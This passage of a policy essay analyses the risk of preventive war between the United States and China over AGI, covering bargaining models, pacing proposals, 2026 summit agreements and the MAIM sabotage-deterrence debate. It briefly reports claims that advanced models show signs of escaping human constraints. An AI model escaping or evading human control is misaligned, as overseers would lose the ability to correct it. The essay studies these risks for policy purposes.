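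If the follower expects to catch up, the leader's promise might have to last only until then. This makes a weak promise more useful, but the leader would still be tempted to act before its advantage disappears.

The leader can also avoid exaggerating what AGI will do. Mueller recommends this in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, because rivals respond to what they expect. But AI companies influence these expectations more than the government does, and they attract investment by making large claims.

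### Limiting or sharing the power itself

All of these devices leave the leader with its new power, or at least with the means to rebuild it. The leader could instead share that power or accept less of it, much as eighteenth-century rulers compensated their rivals with land. In Chadefaux's model, states that can trade power freely never fight, which suggests that this would be more reliable.

The most complete form of restraint would be an agreement not to build superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that limits the size of AI training runs and restricts dangerous research. People could still use today's safe applications. Verification is essential to the proposal because the parties would not trust each other.

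In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why that verification would be so difficult. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power plant without learning much about a country's army. AI is used throughout both the economy and the military, and the civilian and military versions look almost the same. To check whether a country is obeying a limit on AI, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, training data and plans for using AI. A government may fear what its rival would learn from these inspections more than it fears that the rival will cheat.

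Vaynman and Volpe recommend making military uses of AI easy to recognize, rather than limiting AI itself. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would agree on markers for military systems, such as separate hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets. Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach important milestones at about the same time, and their plan could help rivals that are nearly equal to limit particular weapons. It would do much less to reassure a follower that expected another state to gain a decisive lead, because the follower could recognize the leader's weapons and still be overwhelmed by them.

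The two governments may agree on limits more easily where they fear the same thing. Fearon suggests that the United States and China might jointly regulate AI that can help design biological weapons, as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. He expects monitoring to be much harder than it was for nuclear technology. Such an agreement could give the two governments practice in checking each other's claims, though it would not reassure either about the other's AGI.

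The leader could also share access to its AGI. Mueller's examples include joint development and technology exchange between American and Chinese companies. If the leader promised only remote access or a share of future profits, it could cut them off later. The follower would not have to rely on the leader's goodwill if it had its own copy of the model, which the leader would not control.

That permanence also makes copying risky. Mueller warns that sharing technology can make a rival less suspicious but better able to attack. A copy also might not close the gap if the rival lacks enough chips to run it.

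A slower pace would give the leader more time to make concessions. Suppose δ is 0.96, war destroys a fifth of the value, and AGI will raise the leader's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8. If the rise takes one year, Powell's condition holds and bargaining fails. If it takes two, a settlement becomes possible. A larger rise needs more time. By Krainin's condition for shifts that last several years, a rise from 0.5 to 0.95 would have to take at least six years for peace to hold throughout.

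The leader would have little reason to agree to slow down alone, because the follower might catch up. If both agreed to slow down, each would need a way to tell whether the other had done so.

### What the United States and China have agreed

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first dialogue on AI shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. After the visit, the White House announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes China's State Council describing the agreement in nearly the same words. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is".

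The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

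Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. The understanding might make an accidental war less likely, but it would still allow a president to personally order AI to disable China's nuclear forces.

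### Proposals to slow down

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made the most detailed proposal for slowing down of any AI company's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for American laws that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators inside companies, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

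| Step | Whom it binds, and to what | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments, to exchange views | Building and using any kind of AI |
| Incident channel | Both governments, to set up a line of communication | How either responds to an incident |
| Understanding on military AI | Both leaders, by Bessent's account, to keep humans involved | A human order to use AI against the other country |
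| Amodei's proposed laws | Nobody yet; they would bind American companies | Chinese companies |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | One company, by its own choice | Every other company |

None of these steps prevents a state with AGI from using it against a rival. Amodei's waiting period would slow the shift, but two or three months would matter only if several generations of models still lay between today's systems and a decisive one. Terry (2026) also reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

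Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China's Communist Party to catch up. These positions may be good advice for the United States, but they make pacing less reassuring to China, whose leaders could see it as a plan to develop AI at a safer speed while keeping China behind. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai emphasizes that an earlier pause proposal from Anthropic depended on leading laboratories in several countries stopping together, with effective verification.

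The dialogue could be more useful if the two governments used it to prepare for a possible slowdown. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked the American government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP recommends using the talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare verification measures. Without such measures, neither side could rely on the other's promise to slow down, though having them ready would not commit either side to do so.

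### Restraint and resilience

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr of RAND proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for these promises to be enough, but thinks further steps could build on them. In case the promises fail, the United States would also watch rival projects closely, keep up in AI, and make its society and AI industry harder to disrupt.

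Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many uneven steps, with no single moment at which one state could impose its will. If he is right, each step may be small enough to bargain over. If one step gave the leader a decisive advantage, Mazarr's mutual pledge would fail in the same way as the leader's promise of restraint. The follower would have pledged not to attack, but its reason to attack would be strongest just before that step.

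Resilience reduces what the follower gains by striking, whatever it thinks of the leader's intentions. The leader becomes resilient by spreading out its data centers and keeping the ability to retaliate after an attack. Frelinger and Mueller base their strategy on the same idea. But resilience doesn't improve the peace the follower can expect if it holds back.

Protecting AI facilities can undermine reassurance. The leader can reassure a rival by leaving its own facilities open to attack, so that the rival can punish it for breaking a promise. In his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller points out that a state cannot get the full benefit of both protection and vulnerability. He favors measures that avoid this conflict, such as better ways to identify who is behind a covert attack, which would help deter sabotage without threatening anyone.

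## What rivals can see, what they believe and what force could achieve

Building AGI is a choice, like building a nuclear weapon. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a rival can deter that choice by threatening to attack, but only if it would probably notice the attempt in time. If the rival might miss the signs, a state may try to build AGI in secret. The rival may also attack a state that is nowhere near a breakthrough, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq, which had no nuclear program.

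### What shows from outside

Hardware is the easiest part of an AI project to see. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage points out that a few companies make the most advanced chips, and that large data centers need heavy investment and a lot of electricity. Governments can therefore estimate roughly how much computing power a rival has. They may not know who controls it, because one country can run a data center in another. Brundage also doubts that outside signs alone could show whether a data center's work is civilian or military.

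Algorithms are much harder to observe. A better algorithm lets a developer get more from the same chips without any change to the building. Sarah Kreps notes that a rival can count missiles, while progress in AI mostly takes the form of private code and data. Vaynman and Volpe are more optimistic, because private companies lead the field and gain from publicizing their breakthroughs. But they warn that a government could hide military work behind this commercial activity.

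Spies could learn some things that satellite images don't show. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects China to follow technical progress inside American projects, because China has capable intelligence services and American companies have weak security. Brundage cites RAND research that put the leading companies years away from reliably keeping out the most skilled state hackers. But a government that knew exactly what a rival's model could do would still have to guess how the model would change the balance of power, which Delaney considers far harder than tracking technical progress.

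Visible hardware is also weak evidence of a rival's aims, because companies build data centers to make money. Suppose a follower sees a 10 percent chance that its rival is close to a decisive breakthrough, and then observes a huge expansion of the rival's data centers. Suppose also that a rival close to a breakthrough would build on that scale 90 percent of the time, and one that only wanted to sell AI services would do so 60 percent of the time. The expansion should then raise the follower's estimate only to about 14 percent.

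A report from inside the project would give the follower better evidence than the data centers do. Suppose such a report reached the follower 80 percent of the time when a breakthrough was close and 5 percent of the time when it was not. The follower's estimate that a breakthrough was close would then rise from 10 to 64 percent. In Debs and Monteiro's two-period example, the declining state attacks once it is at least half sure. A follower using that threshold would tolerate the data centers but attack after receiving the report, and more than a third of the time it would be attacking when no breakthrough was close.

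### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how threats of sabotage might stop any state from using AI to dominate the others. If one state made a bid for superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project rather than wait for the result. Each state would expect this response, so none would make the bid. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. It says it is not calling for attacks. It argues that something like MAIM may soon exist anyway, and that governments should try to keep it stable.

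The rivals in this account fear that a state could use a superintelligence to dominate them, or lose control of one and endanger everybody. The bargaining models include only the fear of domination. A promise not to dominate rivals would not prevent loss of control, because a government could keep the promise and still build a system it could not control.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a regime of this kind may be the default, and that it could work through sabotage or only the threat of it. The difference matters greatly for the risk of war, because a threat that works keeps the peace, while sabotage is itself a preventive attack, even if a limited one.

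For the threat to work, the follower must detect the bid in time, be willing to act, and be able to stop the project without suffering losses it can't bear. The threat can fail even when each of these is likely. In Debs and Monteiro's example, a rising state that arms gives up 0.1 and gains 0.4 if it isn't stopped, so it holds back only if its chance of being stopped is at least 75 percent. Suppose the follower had a 90 percent chance each of detecting the bid, acting if it did, and succeeding if it acted. A leader with the same payoffs would go ahead, because its chance of being stopped would be only 73 percent.

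AGI development is also harder to deter than building a bomb because AGI has commercial value. If the same investment would bring profits worth another 0.6 unless someone stopped the project, the leader would hold back only if the chance of being stopped was at least 90 percent. The follower would then need a nearly 97 percent chance of success at each of the three steps.

These calculations assume that the leader would lose only its project. A threat of wider damage would deter the leader more, but carrying out that threat would be more dangerous for the follower, and the leader might not believe it.

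The model also has a single government deciding whether to invest. In the United States, companies make most of these decisions, so threatening the government would work only if it could restrain them and chose to. Delaney expects that the government would take more control if China began to interfere with American projects.

### Would the threat work?

Many critics doubt that a follower could tell when to act. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that nuclear deterrence had clear red lines and good visibility, and that AI development has neither. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* calls the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* accepts that MAIM could arise naturally but considers it harder to tell when to act than Hendrycks and his coauthors acknowledge.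 A leader could also advance in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war.

Delaney replies that an unclear line can still deter. Nobody has specified what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably take more risks if it knew that NATO would never fire. A follower could also begin with mild measures, which would show the leader where the line was before either side faced a war. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, governments could get better at monitoring rival projects and interfering with them.

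The comparison with aircraft is only partly convincing, because both sides can see an aircraft cross a border. When the activity is hard to see, an unclear line leaves much more room for mistakes.

Other critics doubt that a follower could carry out the threat. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could disable the other's AI industry without using nuclear weapons. A leader that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to prevent it. Delaney thinks the follower might not have to disable the leader's AI industry, because defending AI projects would take the leader time and money, which might let the follower catch up.

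Delaney divides the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each, given the ones before it. The estimates are a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that China would then take action that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down to avoid a world war. Multiplied together, they give about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would work as described.

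The same figures imply about a 17 percent chance that China would act and the United States would not back down, the outcome most likely to lead to a larger war. These are one analyst's rough guesses. Delaney thinks American leaders would prefer a settlement, especially if China accepted limits on its own AI in return. But they might think China was bluffing, or refuse to settle for fear of looking weak.

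Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, each side has to stay ready to strike first on ambiguous evidence. Mazarr and his colleagues fear that the two governments would watch each other with near-paranoia and that a misreading could start a war.

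*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the threat works only on decision-makers who already believe in it. It also predicts that any such regime will be temporary, because chips and algorithms keep improving. If a dangerous system eventually needed far less hardware, there would be less for a rival to see. But the paper notes that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation, so the dangers of MAIM do not by themselves show that doing without it would be safer.

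Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They say capable states would threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so the useful question is how to make those threats less dangerous. This is a good reply to the objection that MAIM is reckless, but a weaker one to doubts that sabotage would work, because a frightened state with no effective limited option might do nothing or consider something much worse.

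MAIM also gives states a reason to leave their AI projects exposed. Delaney observes that anyone who wanted MAIM to succeed should oppose the highest level of security at AI companies, so that rivals could see what the companies were doing. Weaker security would also make the models easier to steal, and Brundage wants the leading countries to prevent such theft.

### How long an attack would help

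An attack on an AI project could destroy equipment, but the researchers would keep their knowledge. Like the strikes on Iran's nuclear program, an attack might only delay the result. Suppose a follower expects to lose everything it has once its rival gets AGI, and a general war would be as bad for it as losing everything for ten years. Ignoring discounting, the table shows how much risk of that war the follower should accept in exchange for a delay.

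| Delay that the attack would cause | Highest acceptable risk of general war |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 percent |
| 2 years | 20 percent |
| 5 years | 50 percent |

The figures assume that the follower is no better off when the delay ends. If it could use the time to catch up, even six months might save it from domination. Most estimates put China less than a year behind the United States, so a short delay could be enough. But a follower that close can also hope to catch up without attacking.

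An attack that could achieve a long delay would be hard to keep limited. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, explains that a state that expects its attack to stay secret is hard to deter with threats of retaliation. But an attack small enough to hide or deny would probably do less damage. A large one would leave little doubt about who was responsible, and both the United States and China could respond with nuclear weapons.

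The threat of retaliation in kind might not deter a state that is losing the AI race from attacking the leader's AI industry. If an exchange of attacks set back both industries, the leader would lose more. Mueller compares the weaker state to a chess player who would gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen. To deter a limited attack, the leader might therefore have to threaten a broader response, which would be less believable.

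An attack on AI projects could also come during a war over something else, as most attacks on nuclear facilities have. Mueller mentions Taiwan as a possible cause of such a war, and Delaney thinks attacks on AI projects would seem much less extreme once the two countries were fighting. Fear of a rival's AGI could make an existing war harder to limit, even if that fear would not have started a war.

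### Burdette and Demelash's framework

Burdette and Demelash address these questions together in the later version of their RAND paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, summarizes the paper's four variables in *Import AI 430* (2025). Each variable has a counterpart in the bargaining models.

| Variable | What makes an attack more likely | Counterpart in the models |
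|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | A large, fast and lasting advantage for the rival | The size, speed and duration of the rise in p |
| The effectiveness of force | An attack that would stop the decline | How long an attack keeps the rival from rising |
| The cost of force | An attack that would stay cheap and limited | The share of value that war destroys, d |
| Whether conflict seems inevitable | A rival that will attack later or make extreme demands | The terms of the later peace |

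The expected shift in power depends on how quickly AI spreads through the economy and the armed forces. A slow spread lowers the pressure to attack, and rapid self-improvement by AI would raise it.

The leader can influence how much an attack would achieve and how dangerous it would be for the attacker. Burdette and Demelash recommend that AI development not depend on a few vulnerable sites, so that an attacker would need a much larger attack to cause the same delay. A larger attack would also be more likely to provoke a general war. This advice conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable.

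Expected conflict is the variable that reassurance can most easily change. Burdette and Demelash include "excessive coercive demands" in it as well as armed attack, which fits Fearon's model.

In their analysis, the risk is highest when leaders believe that AGI is about to produce a decisive and irreversible shift in power that would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction. They would also have to believe that force could prevent this without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway.

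Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely in absolute terms, and this combination of beliefs is hard to hold. A great power dangerous enough to justify the attack would usually be able to retaliate. The more force an attacker needed to stop the rival's AI industry, the harder it would be to believe that the war would stay limited. The attacker would also have to be confident about the effects of a technology that nobody had yet used.

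A state that already had AGI would be less uncertain. It would know what its own system could do and might be able to use that system in an attack. This may help explain why Burdette and Demelash worry more about an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI.

### When the belief is wrong

Fearon may be right that AGI could not remove a rival's nuclear deterrent, but a government could still go to war because it believed that it could. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that the danger depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders expect it to do. He lists four powers that enthusiasts have claimed for AGI, any of which could frighten a government even if it was impossible: unstoppable military and cyber offense, invulnerability to nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and the ability to manipulate a rival's political system.

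Mueller also thinks that leaders are generally reluctant to take large risks knowingly when they go to war. Uncertainty about AGI could therefore restrain them, since they might not want to gamble on a danger of unknown size and timing, but it could also make them afraid to wait. The abstract of one of his earlier papers, posted as RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, allows for both possibilities.

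The bargaining models suggest that doubt about whether AGI would be decisive favors peace, because it lowers the expected loss from waiting. They also suggest that doubt about when AGI will arrive is more dangerous if leaders are already convinced it will be decisive, because any month might then be their last chance to act.

Clark thinks the risk of conflict over AI depends largely on whether leaders believe in very powerful AI. This creates a dilemma for their advisers, because a government that doesn't understand the technology can't prepare for it, but one that fully accepts the most dramatic forecasts has more reason to attack. Mueller recommends avoiding exaggeration, but that solves only part of the problem, because the dramatic forecasts may be right.

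### Whether a faster race would be safer

Kreps bases her case for a fast, open race on the work of the political scientist Robert Jervis. He showed that when states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, each may assume the worst and respond in ways that frighten the other. Kreps blames this uncertainty for the repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. She argues that if AGI came sooner and rivals could watch its progress, they would have less time to misjudge each other.

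She also hopes that AGI would make war less likely. Governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see how an adversary might interpret a blockade or sanctions. If rival systems gave similar forecasts, the two sides might at least agree on the likely consequences of their actions.

Brundage argues that the Cold War superpowers needed many years to develop the ideas, habits and lines of communication that made nuclear deterrence fairly stable, while AI could transform the situation in weeks or months. A government might think it had almost no time to act before a point of no return. Automated systems could also escalate a clash before any leader understood what was happening.

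Competition was already weakening precautions when Brundage wrote in 2025. Three leading companies' policies allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors relaxed theirs. Outside testing of new models took days or weeks, though companies had sometimes held earlier models back for months.

If each year of ambiguity carried a 2 percent chance of a mistaken attack, the total risk would be about 33 percent over 20 years but 10 percent over five. The five-year race would therefore be safer unless its greater speed raised the yearly risk to about 8 percent. Kreps in effect assumes that the yearly risk would stay below that level, while Brundage in effect allows that it might not.

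Kreps's argument depends more on whether rivals can see each other's progress than on how fast they advance. She assumes that governments could track this progress through published tests and estimates of computing power. But she concedes that a state that revealed its progress while its rival stayed secretive could put itself at a disadvantage, and that China might prefer secrecy. A fast race without openness would be the worst combination in the models, because the follower would have less time to detect the shift in power and the leader less time to offer concessions.

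Seeing a rival's program clearly does not always prevent war. In Bas and Coe's model, a state with a perfect view of the program may wait to attack until the rival is close to success. Openness prevents war more reliably if it begins early, while the leader can still decide to hold back.

Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. The rapid progress of AI agents since then fits Brundage's forecast better. If that progress continues, governments will face a fast race whether or not they think one is safer, and their main decision will be how open to make it.

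### What American and Chinese leaders seem to believe

Mazarr writes that American officials and AI executives assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports of official Chinese thinking suggest that China's experts see the competition as gradual and do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They consider using AI as important as having the best model. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models like today's can lead to superintelligence.

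Official Chinese writing took a more alarmed tone in November 2026. An essay on challenges in global AI governance in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to a LessWrong post from that month, *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

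Axios described the dialogue the two governments announced in September 2026 as being about "super intelligence". After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control".

The Qiushi essay warns of losing control of AI, not of American domination. A government that mainly feared losing control would have reason to limit every advanced project, including its own, and a mutual agreement could satisfy it. If it mainly feared domination, it would want to continue its own project and hold back its rival's. The essay is therefore some evidence of Chinese interest in shared limits, but little evidence that Chinese leaders are close to the beliefs that Burdette and Demelash consider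 most dangerous.

Public statements are weak evidence of what leaders privately expect. A government that wanted to slow a rival could publish warnings about superintelligence without believing them, and one considering an attack would have reason to sound calm.
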